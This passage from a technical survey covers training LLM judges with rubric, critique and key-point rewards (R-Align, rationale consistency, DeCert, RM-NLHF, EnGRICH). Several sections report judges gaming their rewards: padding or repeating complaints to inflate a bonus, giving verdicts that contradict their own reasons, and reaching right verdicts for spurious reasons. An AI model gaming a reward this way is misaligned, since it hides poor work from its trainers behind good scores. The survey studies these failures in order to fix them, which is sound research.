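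The ablations tested a 9-billion-parameter judge on 373 shopping decisions, counting a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders of the replies. The judge's accuracy was 68.6% at the start of this stage. Training with the evidence reward alone lowered it to 54.2% and reduced the overlap between the judge's criteria and the teacher's. The verdict reward alone gave 70.2%, and both together gave 73.2%. Evidence checks thus help when combined with a verdict reward, though the three-point gain over the verdict reward alone amounts to 11 decisions.

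The last stage added pairs in which both products meet the stated requirements and only the shopper's habits favour one of them. This raised accuracy by 5.1 points compared with ordinary further training, but lowered the overlap with the teacher's criteria by 6.3. Sun and colleagues suggest the judge had found useful criteria the teacher had missed. It may also have learned criteria that predict purchases without being good reasons for them. The overlap measure compares words, so some of the drop could come from rephrasing.

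The 27-billion-parameter version scored 82.6%, compared with 80.4% for the best prompted model and 66.2% for a scalar model trained on the same preferences. Letting it search for product information and reviews raised its score to 87.4%. A separate reward for searching only when necessary cut the share of judgments that used a search from 96% to 22% without reducing accuracy.

Taobao then used the judge to train an assistant that answers more than 100,000 queries a day. In offline tests with GRPO, the assistant's overall score rose from 0.653 to 0.728, compared with 0.715 when a Gemini model calibrated by experts supplied the reward. In a 14-day trial with real users, the share of conversations with effective help rose by 1.39 percentage points (p = 0.043) and satisfaction by 2.33 points (p = 0.008). Few rubric-trained judges have been tested on outcomes that don't depend on another language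 model's grading. But the trial did not include an assistant trained with the Gemini judge, so it supports the training procedure as a whole rather than the criterion rewards in particular.

### What a teacher's labels can teach

Criterion labels from stronger models work well for training a judge to do a well-defined job reliably. The Huawei judge learned to choose the right kind of check every time, and its grades came close to its teachers'. The labels are also cheap and can transfer a skill to a smaller, faster model. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) uses imitation alone to train an 8-billion-parameter judge on a 32-billion-parameter model's decisions about which criteria an answer meets.

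Taking the median of the teachers' scores removes one model's error, but not an error that most of the teachers share, such as overrating confident jargon. The Huawei judge's 95.0% accuracy measures its agreement with models of the kind that trained it. In the E-GenRM experiments, the same model wrote the example evaluations and checked the facts, so it could miss its own mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures judges against the majority vote of a panel of models, which has the same limitation. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues avoid some of this dependence by fine-tuning their judge at Meta on rubric evaluations by people, which cost more to collect.

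Labels for a fixed rubric also don't teach a judge which criteria belong in it. A judge that agrees perfectly with the labels on "has a friendly tone" would still not help a tenant who needs the date. C2 addresses this with preference labels, but a criterion that bans greetings can still pass. Even when a judge grades a sensible criterion correctly, it may have recognised a good answer without using the criterion's wording. Reversing the criterion and checking whether the grade also reverses would test this more directly than measuring further agreement with the teachers.

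## Right verdicts for wrong reasons, and rewards for the critique

Accuracy scores count it as a success when a judge picks the better reply only because it is shorter. In February 2026, two teams measured how often this kind of success occurs by comparing judges' critiques with reference reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026), from Alibaba, used reasons that people had written. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026), from StepFun, used reasons that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written or compiled. Both teams then rewarded judges for giving those reasons.

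Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually describes a model that hides its real goals and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. The experiments don't examine intent, and a judge that has learned to prefer shorter replies isn't trying to deceive anyone. *R-Align*'s term, "spurious correctness", describes the problem better.

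### Splitting human critiques into single reasons

The HelpSteer3 annotators wrote free prose, which is hard to compare with a judge's critique. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 turn the comments on each pair into a list of separate reasons. GPT-5 kept concrete faults it could confirm in the answers and dropped vague remarks, duplicates and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The test set has 1,000 pairs from general conversation, code, science and multilingual prompts, with three to seven reasons per pair. The team checked 93 cases by hand and found the lists faithful to the original comments.

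In one example, a user asks for ads for a game called Tips that convey the idea of playing in advance and keep to a "count limit" of 100. The human list has four reasons. Answer A leaves out the name of the game, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly chose B. o3 counted the characters, pointed out the missing name and acknowledged B's omission, which covers three of the four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them. It credited B for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", but never checked whether the ads kept to the limit.

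To score a judge, a second model compares the judge's list with the human one. It gives each match a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the judge identified the same fault with the same evidence. "B is more accurate" earns 0 because it does not say where A goes wrong. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several specific ones. The measure, called rationale consistency, is

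consistency = (1/N) Σₙ Sₙ / Hₙ

where N is the number of pairs, Hₙ is the number of human reasons for pair n, and Sₙ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives. For the ads, o3 gets 3/4 and o3-mini gets 0. During testing, every judge lists the same number of reasons, for example five, so it can't gain by writing a long list. The formula ignores the verdict, so a judge can name the right faults and still pick the wrong answer.

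Among 19 recent models, even the best had a consistency of only about 0.4. Models with similar accuracy also differed in consistency. The consistency of o3-mini was almost 50% below that of o3, and Gemini 3 Flash was well below Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of matching model made little difference, since scores from a Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1 agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.983). The team also built a second test set of 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators, and models ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation of 0.85).

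### Rewarding the reasons and the verdict together

For training, Wang and colleagues use average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit when the relevant results come first. The judge must list its reasons in order of importance. Its reward is

r = AP · 1(v = v\*), where AP = (1/H) Σₖ P(k) · mₖ

Here H is the number of human reasons, mₖ is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. The last factor of the reward is the usual outcome reward.

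Suppose people gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. Then P(1) = 1 and P(3) = 2/3, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. The judge's reward is 0.42 if it picks the right answer and 0 otherwise. The reward for a right answer would be 0.50 if the matches were the judge's first and second reasons, and 0.16 if they were its fourth and fifth.

Unmatched reasons at the end of the list do not lower the reward, and the team did not limit the number of reasons during training. A judge could therefore raise its reward by adding more reasons, since another one might match. The test fixes the length of the list, so this cannot inflate the reported consistency.

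With the combined reward, GRPO can also learn from a group in which all eight verdicts are right. If four of the judgments earn 0.42 and the other four match no human reason and earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1 instead of all being 0.

The team also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, since it could list the faults of reply A, choose A anyway and still earn the full reward. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the outcome reward prevents this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also rewards resemblance to human critiques, but compares whole critiques instead of individual reasons.

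### What label-only training does to the reasons

Wang and colleagues trained some judges with the combined reward and others with the outcome reward alone, keeping everything else the same. A small Qwen model did the matching during training and DeepSeek-R1 did it in the test, so a judge could not score well just by exploiting quirks of the Qwen model. The last column shows the share of the judge's reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other.

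| Judge | Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Consistency, creative writing | One-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 | 17.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.211 | 0.168 | 62.0% |
| Combined reward | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.05% |

Label-only training moved the judge's reasons away from the human reasons, even though both judges earned nearly the same outcome reward throughout. Checking an answer in detail takes effort, and a judge can earn the verdict reward without doing it. The label-only judge also gave more reasons that were only about style and more that nobody could verify from the answers.

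One-sided praise can be a good reason for a verdict. "Reply B gives the exact date" praises one reply without mentioning the other, yet it names the fact that decides the case, so the 62% figure for one-sided praise doesn't measure the share of bad reasons. GPT-5 also kept only faults when it compiled the human lists, so a judge rewarded for matching them has little to gain from praise of any kind. This may partly explain the drop to 0.05%.

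On creative writing, the combined reward raised consistency by only 1.4 points over the untrained judge, compared with 12.1 points on HelpSteer3. The training data came from HelpSteer3, so the judge may have learned in large part which faults those annotators tend to mention. The judge trained with the combined reward still scored 8.5 points above the label-only judge on creative writing, mainly because label-only training had made the reasons worse there.

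The combined reward also made the verdicts more accurate:

| Starting model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Combined | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Combined | 87.1 | 82.0 |

These are large gains for a change in the reward alone. P-GenRM's process reward added only about one point over an outcome reward alone. One likely reason for the difference is that the human reasons contain information that the labels lack, such as which line of a program has the error. For the larger judge, accuracy on JudgeBench's coding pairs rose from 76.2% to 95.2%.

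The team then used the two 30-billion-parameter judges to train policies for 90 steps. On the difficult prompts of Arena Hard v2, a test in which a language model compares answers, the policy's score rose from 12.6% to 19.1% with the label-only judge and to 21.2% with the combined one, though the confidence intervals of the two results overlap. On the creative-writing prompts, the score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the label-only judge and to 69.1% with the combined one, and the intervals are well apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a policy can ignore more easily when the judge doesn't check them.

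### R-Align: one yes-or-no question about the critique

Lai and colleagues do not count individual reasons. They use a meta-judge, a model that grades another judge's critique, to decide whether the critique contains the main reason for the preference. The meta-judge sees the prompt, both answers, a reference critique and the judge's critique, and works in three steps:

1. It reads the reference and picks out the decisive factors, such as a factual error or an ignored instruction, leaving aside polite or generic remarks.
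2. It checks whether the judge's critique explicitly names those factors.
3. It accepts or rejects the critique as a whole.

If the reference points to a calculation error and the judge criticizes the tone, the meta-judge rejects the critique even though both prefer the same answer. It also rejects vague claims such as "A is more detailed". In an invented example from *R-Align*, a user says a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and offers advice in bullet points, while the other lectures on the amygdala. A judge that picks the first reply for its bullet points chooses correctly but overlooks the sympathy.

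The references come from Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, it merges the comments of three annotators into one critique and must treat their findings as fact. For the other datasets, which have only labels, it is told which answer won and explains why.

The team reports three figures for each judge. Label accuracy is the ordinary share of right verdicts. Spurious correctness is the share of those right verdicts whose critiques the meta-judge rejects. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reason right:

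fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

For example, the 14-billion-parameter judge trained only on labels was right on 75.5% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, but 46.9% of those right verdicts were spurious. Its fidelity score is therefore 0.755 × 0.531 = 0.401. It was right for the reference reasons on about 40% of the pairs, and right for other reasons, or for none that the meta-judge accepted, on about 35%.

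R-Align gives a judgment a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the meta-judge accepts the critique, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of eight judgments on the notice, the four that found the missing date would earn 1. The two lucky guesses would earn 0, the same as the two wrong verdicts. Unlike average precision, this reward gives no partial credit to a critique that finds one decisive fault and misses another.

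Running Gemini for every training judgment would have cost too much, so GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, served as the meta-judge during training. Its decisions agreed fairly closely with Gemini's, with an F1 of 84 to 91 on the three test sets. The team trained Qwen3 models with PPO on existing preference collections and HelpSteer3, and compared them with judges that received only the outcome reward:

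| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 spurious | HelpSteer3 fidelity | RewardBench 2 fidelity | PPE fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 62.4 | 34.1 |
| 8B, outcome reward | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 33.5 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 70.3 | 41.4 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 70.2 | 41.1 |
| 14B, outcome reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 62.5 | 35.6 |
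| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 78.5 | 48.1 |

At 14 billion parameters, label-only training lowered fidelity on all three test sets, which agrees with the results at Alibaba. At 8 billion parameters, fidelity rose slightly on two of the sets and fell slightly on the third, so label-only training evidently doesn't always damage a judge's reasons.

R-Align improved the judge's fidelity in every case but had much less effect on the accuracy of its verdicts. Compared with the outcome reward, it changed the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by less than one point on each test set. The 14-billion-parameter judge's only large gain was on RewardBench 2, where accuracy rose from 88.1% to 92.0%.

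### Does fidelity predict a better policy?

Lai and colleagues became interested in critiques after comparing two judges with almost identical accuracy, an untrained Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, the larger judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*. They scored 74.1% and 74.7% respectively on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human preferences. The team trained the same policy with each judge. The reward kept rising in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's right verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, and the gap was similar or larger on the other test sets.

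Two judges can differ in many ways besides their critiques, so the team also trained Qwen3-8B policies with the six judges in the table above. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written beforehand. The policy earned 1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost or was much longer than the other. The second column below is the average score on two mathematics contests, a science test, a coding test and IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

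| Judge | Mathematics, science, code and instructions | WildBench | Arena Hard v2 | MultiChallenge | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 57.8 | 72.8 | 26.5 | 42.9 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 57.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome reward | 53.7 | 84.3 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 89.2 | 59.5 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 56.0 | 83.7 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 59.1 |
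| 14B, outcome reward | 55.8 | 88.1 | 55.9 | 51.7 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 92.6 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.7 |

At each size, the R-Align judge produced the best policy on average, about two points ahead of the label-only judge. All of the improvement over the starting policy came from the three conversation tests, which are graded by language models. On the other five tests, every judge made the policy worse on average. The policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter R-Align judge scored slightly lower on all five. With the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge, the policy's IFBench score fell from 32.0 to 26.9, the lowest of any run in the table, and its score on the 2025 mathematics contest fell from 67.6 to 64.2. The label-only judge lowered the contest score more, to 58.3. An untrained 8-billion-parameter judge preserved these abilities better than its R-Align version, although it improved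 conversation less.

Lai and colleagues then correlated each judge's test scores with the average performance of the policy it had trained. Label accuracy predicted policy quality poorly, with correlations of 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE. For the fidelity score, the correlations were 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96.

These correlations rest on only seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B, and the six are not independent because they come from two starting models. RRM-32B strongly influences the result because its accuracy is ordinary but its policy collapsed. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still predicts better on every test set, but accuracy is no longer nearly useless. On HelpSteer3, the gap shrinks to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity.

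### How far the reference can be trusted

In the tests of R-Align, Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the references, graded the critiques as the meta-judge, and was one of the judges under test. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three test sets, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%. On PPE, its verdicts were right only 62.7% of the time, about as often as an untrained Qwen3-8B's, yet the meta-judge accepted the reason for nearly every right verdict. Some of this must reflect real ability, because GPT-5 with reasoning also did well, with rates between 3.4% and 11.7%. But a model has an obvious advantage when it compares its own critique with a reference it wrote.

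Lai and colleagues checked the meta-judge, Gemini, against human annotators on 53 HelpSteer3 cases and report an F1 of 0.90. All 53 critiques came from the untrained Qwen3-14B, so the check could not reveal a bias towards Gemini's own critiques. The annotators also worked from the same references as Gemini, so the check tested only whether Gemini compares two critiques correctly, which is easier than knowing why one answer is better.

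On the label-only datasets, Gemini had to defend the given winner regardless of its own assessment of the answers. If there was no important difference, it was instructed to explain how minor factors such as tone or brevity justified the label. When a label is wrong or close to arbitrary, the reference is therefore a justification made up after the fact, the same fault that *RubricBench* finds in generative judges.

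Another objection to both methods is that a judge can give a sound reason for its verdict that the reference lacks. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One reply suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized". The human list has three complaints about this reply: it offers no evidence for the remark, it doesn't deny the false claim, and it digresses about metaphors. GPT-5 found all three, but the second reason it gave was an additional one, that the reply turns to Howe when the minister named Hurd was Douglas Hurd. One annotator had also mentioned the first name, but the program that compiled the list had discarded the remark as irrelevant.

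GPT-5 still gets a perfect consistency score here, because that measure doesn't count unmatched reasons. As a training reward, average precision would count the remark about Hurd as a mistake. With matches in first, third and fourth place, the reward is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.81. Without that remark, it would be 1.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it more theoretical than practical. They note that strong models from several companies agree with the references on nearly all the pairs they judge correctly, which suggests that good preference data usually have one clear explanation. The same model wrote the references and graded the agreement, however, which weakens their argument. Strong models may also write more thorough critiques, which are more likely to mention what the reference contains.

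By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that even frontier models recovered only about 40% of the reasons people gave on HelpSteer3, and they conclude that language models can't yet replace people as a source of reasons. The two results are compatible because R-Align requires a critique to contain the decisive factor, while rationale consistency gives credit for each fault the annotators listed, including minor ones. A judge that says only "Reply A never gives the day" could pass the first test and score 25% on the second.

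### Grading a critique without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, argue that agreement with a reference is the wrong thing to measure. A critique can differ from the reference and be valid, or resemble it and rest on a false claim. Their method, DeCert, instead treats a critique as an argument for the verdict and gives it three scores:

- Soundness: whether the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows from the claims before it
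- Coverage: whether the critique deals with the important differences between the answers, which another model lists without seeing the critique
- Decision support: whether the confirmed claims are enough to justify the verdict

The overall grade is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a critique that fails completely on one of them gets 0.

Decision support depends on fixed weights. For general prompts, correctness and following instructions count 0.30 each, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. The calculation assumes the worst about every criterion that the critique leaves open. If the critique contains no confirmed ties, it comes to

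decision support = (1 + w_for − w_against − w_open) / 2

where the three terms are the total weights of the criteria that favour the verdict, oppose it or remain open. Suppose a critique of the notice says only that reply A ignores the instruction to include the date. Following instructions favours B and the rest is open, so the score is (1 + 0.30 − 0.70) / 2 = 0.30. If the critique also establishes that A is less complete, the score rises to 0.55. The formula thus gives a low mark to a critique that names only the decisive fault, and has its own idea of what a good reason looks like.

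DeCert uses these grades for imitation and DPO instead of reinforcement learning. In about 3,000 of its roughly 8,000 training pairs, both judgments reach the same right verdict, but one is better argued. The Qwen3-8B version scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, where a verdict had to be right in both orders. A judge trained on verdicts alone from the same data source scored 73.5% and 48.3%. DeCert also brought its judge closer to the human reasons, raising average precision on the HelpSteer3 lists from 0.206 to 0.262. The training used no human critiques, so a judge can apparently learn some of what people look for through checks on arguments.

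In the same tests, the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge scored 72.8% on RM-Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench, about level with the judge trained on verdicts alone. The two judges differed in both training data and method, so the comparison does not isolate the value of reference reasons. The scores are consistent with R-Align's own results at this size, where better reasons barely changed the verdicts.

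DeCert still relies on language models to list the important differences and check the claims, and those models can also be wrong. Liang, Wang and colleagues call this the Matryoshka doll problem in *DUAL RM*, because every model that checks a judge needs another model to check it, and the chain ends only with more human annotation. They propose rewarding a critique for its effect on the quality of answers, without checking its reasoning. That avoids the need for a reference, but a critique could improve answers and still misstate why one answer is better.

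None of these rewards establishes that the stated reason led to the verdict. A judge could prefer reply B because it is shorter, then look for a fault in reply A to cite in the critique. If it reports the missing date, it earns the full reward under both R-Align and average precision. Conversely, a judge may notice the missing date but write only that B is "more useful". Sun and colleagues concede that the quality of a critique does not reveal how the judge decided. Wang and colleagues want the verdict to follow necessarily from the reasons, but their reward only requires both to be right. In their failed experiment with rewarding reasons alone, the judge learned to list the faults people had found but then gave verdicts that contradicted its list.

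## Learning from negative feedback

Most of the human critiques in HelpSteer3 name faults, and the rewards for critiques described so far depend heavily on them. Negative feedback can enter training at four points, shown here for the landlord's notice:

| Where it enters | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A critique that names a fault | "Reply A never gives the day" | The judge earns more if its own critique names the same fault |
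| A negative criterion | "Omits the date of the shut-off", weight −5 | Every summary without the date loses 5 points |
| A hard rejected answer | A copy of reply B that says 15 May | Length and style no longer separate the replies, so the judge has to check the date |
| A penalty on the judge's output | The judge picks B, then switches to A | The judge loses more than for an ordinary wrong verdict |

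P-GenRM and E-GenRM both finished their training on hard pairs, and C2 used misleading rubrics in a similar way. Of the 60,000 pairs that Li and colleagues used for EnGRICH, 8,000 are math solutions that share their opening steps, after which one continues correctly and the other doesn't. The judge still receives only a label, but these pairs isolate the error especially well because the two solutions differ in little else.

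### Flawed critiques behind right verdicts

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* presents RM-NLHF, a method developed at Alibaba. The team first measured how often models reach a correct result through flawed reasoning. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' solutions to mathematics problems with reference solutions, and judges' critiques of HelpSteer3 preference pairs with the human critiques. Models very rarely reached a correct mathematical answer through invalid reasoning. On the preference pairs, however, a flawed critique accompanied 44.2% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 26.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

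In one example, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The human critic rejects reply B for historical inaccuracies. The judge also prefers reply A, but for its structure, and rates both replies as factually correct.

A critique counts as flawed here if it shares too little with the human critique, even if its reasons are sound. Wrong verdicts almost never came with a good critique, partly because a reason counts as a match only if it faults the same reply as the human reason.

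### A bonus for naming the right fault

To find a usable reward, the team hand-labeled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and tested how often different methods agreed with those labels. In one method, a model grades the critique directly, without seeing the human critique. The others use F1 to measure the overlap between the model's critique and the human one, counting either every point or only the main ones. The table gives each method's agreement with the labels in percent.

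| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | 73.5 | 49.0 | 26.5 |
| Overlap with all human points | 85.7 | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| Overlap with the main human points | 91.8 | 85.7 | 73.5 |

Each case is worth two percentage points. GPT-5-mini's result rose from 24 cases to 42 when it could compare main points with a human critique, a large difference even in a sample this small. Restricting the comparison to the main points improved its result by only four cases. GPT-4o-mini did much worse than chance at direct grading, perhaps because it accepted nearly every critique.

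The team chose GPT-5-mini and the main points, at $2 per million tokens instead of $15 for Gemini. The judge's reward is

- −1 if the format is invalid
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ · b if the verdict is right

Here b is 1 if the F1 overlap is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose the human critique of the notice makes one main point, the missing date. A judge that picks B and names only the missing date has an F1 of 1 and gets the bonus. If it adds a second main point, about the greeting, precision falls to 1/2 and F1 to 0.67, so it still gets the bonus. With a third point, F1 falls to exactly 0.5 and the judge gets no bonus. An extra point lowers F1 by the same amount whether it is true or false.

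Rewarding recall alone would not limit the number of complaints. A judge that lists twenty complaints has a recall of 1 as long as one of them is the missing date. When the team tried recall as the reward, the judge learned to write far too many complaints, and its test scores fell while its training reward rose.

F1 delayed this problem but did not remove it. In longer runs, the judge began repeating the same complaint. The critiques became extremely long and the bonus kept rising, while the verdicts got worse. The team then told GPT-5-mini to check for repetition first and to give a repetitive critique a score of 0.

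### Extending the bonus to pairs without critiques

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. In a test with critiques for half of HelpSteer3, adding the bonus to the verdict reward only on pairs with critiques did worse than rewarding only the verdict on every pair. The team attributes this to conflicting reward signals.

Their solution is a second model, MetaRM, which learns to predict the reward. It takes the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique, and outputs a single number. If λ is 0.5 and MetaRM predicts 1.3 for a judgment with the right verdict, the reward is 1.3. If MetaRM predicts 0.8, the reward is still 1, because a right verdict always gets at least 1. A wrong verdict gets 0 whatever MetaRM predicts.

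MetaRM first learns from critiques that the untrained judge writes. As training changes the judge, its critiques look less like those examples, and a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate. The online version therefore updates MetaRM at every step on fresh critiques of the HelpSteer3 pairs, for which GPT-5-mini can compute the true bonus, before using it on the other pairs. In the half-and-half test, average accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 53.5% without MetaRM, 54.9% with a fixed one and 55.5% with the online one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 61.7%, 62.7% and 63.6%. Updating MetaRM too aggressively eliminated most of the gain.

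In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the bonus averaged 63.4% over seven test sets, compared with 61.6% for the same judge trained on the same data without it. The published average for this judge, RM-NLHF, is 64.8%, which does not match its seven scores. Accuracy was higher with the bonus on all seven sets. When the team also gave the bonus for wrong verdicts, the average was 62.8%. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for the RM-R1 judge, which was built on the same model but trained on other data. Scalar models still did better at the smaller size, where the best 8-billion-parameter one averaged 68.7%.

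The bonus made a larger difference when the team used the judges to choose among candidate programs. The answering model passed 77.1% of the HumanEval+ coding tests on its own. Using the label-only judge to choose the best of eight attempts lowered this to 75.0%, while using the RM-NLHF judge raised it to 86.0%. The team also trained a policy with each judge. On Arena Hard v2, the RM-NLHF policy won 52.3% of direct comparisons with the label-only policy and lost 39.4%, averaged over four grading models, and its answers were shorter.

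The RM-NLHF judge also used a wider vocabulary in its critiques, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the HelpSteer3 validation set, compared with 1,633 for the label-only judge. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. Some of this change may come from vocabulary the judge picked up from the annotators.

Having GPT-5-mini grade critiques while the judge was still writing others increased the time per training step from 156 to 196 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter judge. Over 1,200 steps on 32 A100 processors, that is about 65 hours instead of 52. For the 32-billion-parameter judge, each step took 17% longer. These figures exclude the fees for GPT-5-mini and the cost of collecting the human critiques.

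### EnGRICH: matched, missing or incorrect

Li and colleagues argue that reducing a critique to one number wastes most of its content. EnGRICH uses two helper models during training. A rubric writer reads the prompt and both answers and lists one to five key points that a good critique should mention. A checker then compares the judge's critique with each key point and marks the point as matched, missing or incorrect. "Incorrect" means that the critique addresses the point but gets it wrong. For the notice, the result could be:

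| Key point | The judge's critique | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A never gives the day | "A leaves out the date" | Matched |
| Reply B gives the date and hours | "B has 14 May, 9 am to 1 pm" | Matched |
| Reply A spends words on a greeting and thanks | Nothing | Missing |
| Reply B stays under 60 words | "B is over the word limit" | Incorrect |

If m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the critique's score is

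Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With m = 2, u = 1 and e = 1, this is 4/7, or 0.57. If the critique left out the false claim about the word limit, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67, because an omission lowers the score less than an error does. If it stated correctly that B stays within the limit, the score would be 6/7, or 0.86.

The judge's reward has the same structure as in RM-NLHF. It is −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 + 0.5 · Keypoint-F1 for a correct verdict. The critique in the table would receive a reward of 1.29 if the judge picked B.

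EnGRICH also uses the marks to get a training signal from pairs on which all eight sampled verdicts are wrong. Ordinary GRPO gets none from such a group because every reward is 0. Suppose all eight judgments of the notice prefer the friendly reply A. EnGRICH picks one at random and has the judge revise it. The revision prompt contains the judge's earlier critique and the marked key points, including the one about the missing day, but not the right verdict. The revised judgment replaces the original in the group only if it picks B.

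The finished judge will not have the key points, so the algorithm removes them and the earlier critique from the input. It then raises the probability that the judge writes the revised judgment after reading only the prompt and the two replies.

A revision worth 1.29 gives a group average of 0.16, so the revised judgment has an advantage of +1.13 and each of the seven others has −0.16. EnGRICH does not divide these by the standard deviation. Because the judge wrote the revision with help, the algorithm reduces its influence. With the published settings, the revision has about a twelfth of the effect of an ordinary judgment with the same advantage. Most of the adjustment therefore comes from making the seven wrong judgments less likely, and the judge learns relatively little from the text of the revised one.

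Training for the rubric writer and the checker starts with 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs that have human critiques. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, turns these critiques into reference key points, which the rubric writer learns to imitate, and supplies example marks for the checker. The checker then stays fixed, while the rubric writer continues training alongside the judge. On the HelpSteer3 pairs, the rubric writer's reward is higher when its key points rank the judge's critiques in the same order as the reference key points do. On the other 48,000 pairs, its reward is higher when critiques with correct verdicts score above those with wrong ones. This second reward resembles the preference-consistency reward for rubrics and can also favour key points about incidental features of the better answer.

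Li and colleagues trained each method on two models and averaged accuracy over seven test sets:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitation of human critiques and verdicts | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| GRPO with the label only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH scored highest of these methods on every test set with both models. RM-NLHF scored almost the same as label-only training, although its developers had measured a gain of nearly two points. Those developers used more data and started from models that already reasoned at length, and Li and colleagues may have tuned RM-NLHF less carefully than their own method.

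When used as the reward for training a policy, the Gemma judge trained with EnGRICH raised the policy's accuracy on IFEval from 84.8% to 87.1%, while the label-only judge lowered it to 83.7%. The trained judge runs without the helpers and takes about as long as the other judges. Training takes more computation because the checker compares up to 32 combinations of critique and rubric for each pair. Li and colleagues found the total overhead comparable to that of RM-NLHF.

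### Negative criteria and their signs

A negative criterion describes a fault in advance, so it can apply to any answer to the prompt, whereas a critique names a fault in one particular answer. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses negative criteria to train policies, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as a fixed judge. Its method, CoCA, gives faults negative weights and divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights alone, which keeps full marks at 1. In the first rubric for the notice, the positive weights add up to 10, so reply B scores 10/10 and reply A scores 4/10. An answer that meets none of the positive criteria and contains a greeting scores −0.1.

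When a criterion describes a fault, the judge has to answer "true" if the fault is present. A judge that answers "true" to mean "this reply is fine" penalizes replies without the fault and not those with it. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for staying under 60 words, 2 for telling tenants to store water and −5 for "omits the date of the shut-off". Replies A and B both meet the first two criteria, but only A omits the date, so A should score 0 and B should score 5. If the judge misreads the last criterion for both replies, A scores 5 and B scores 0.

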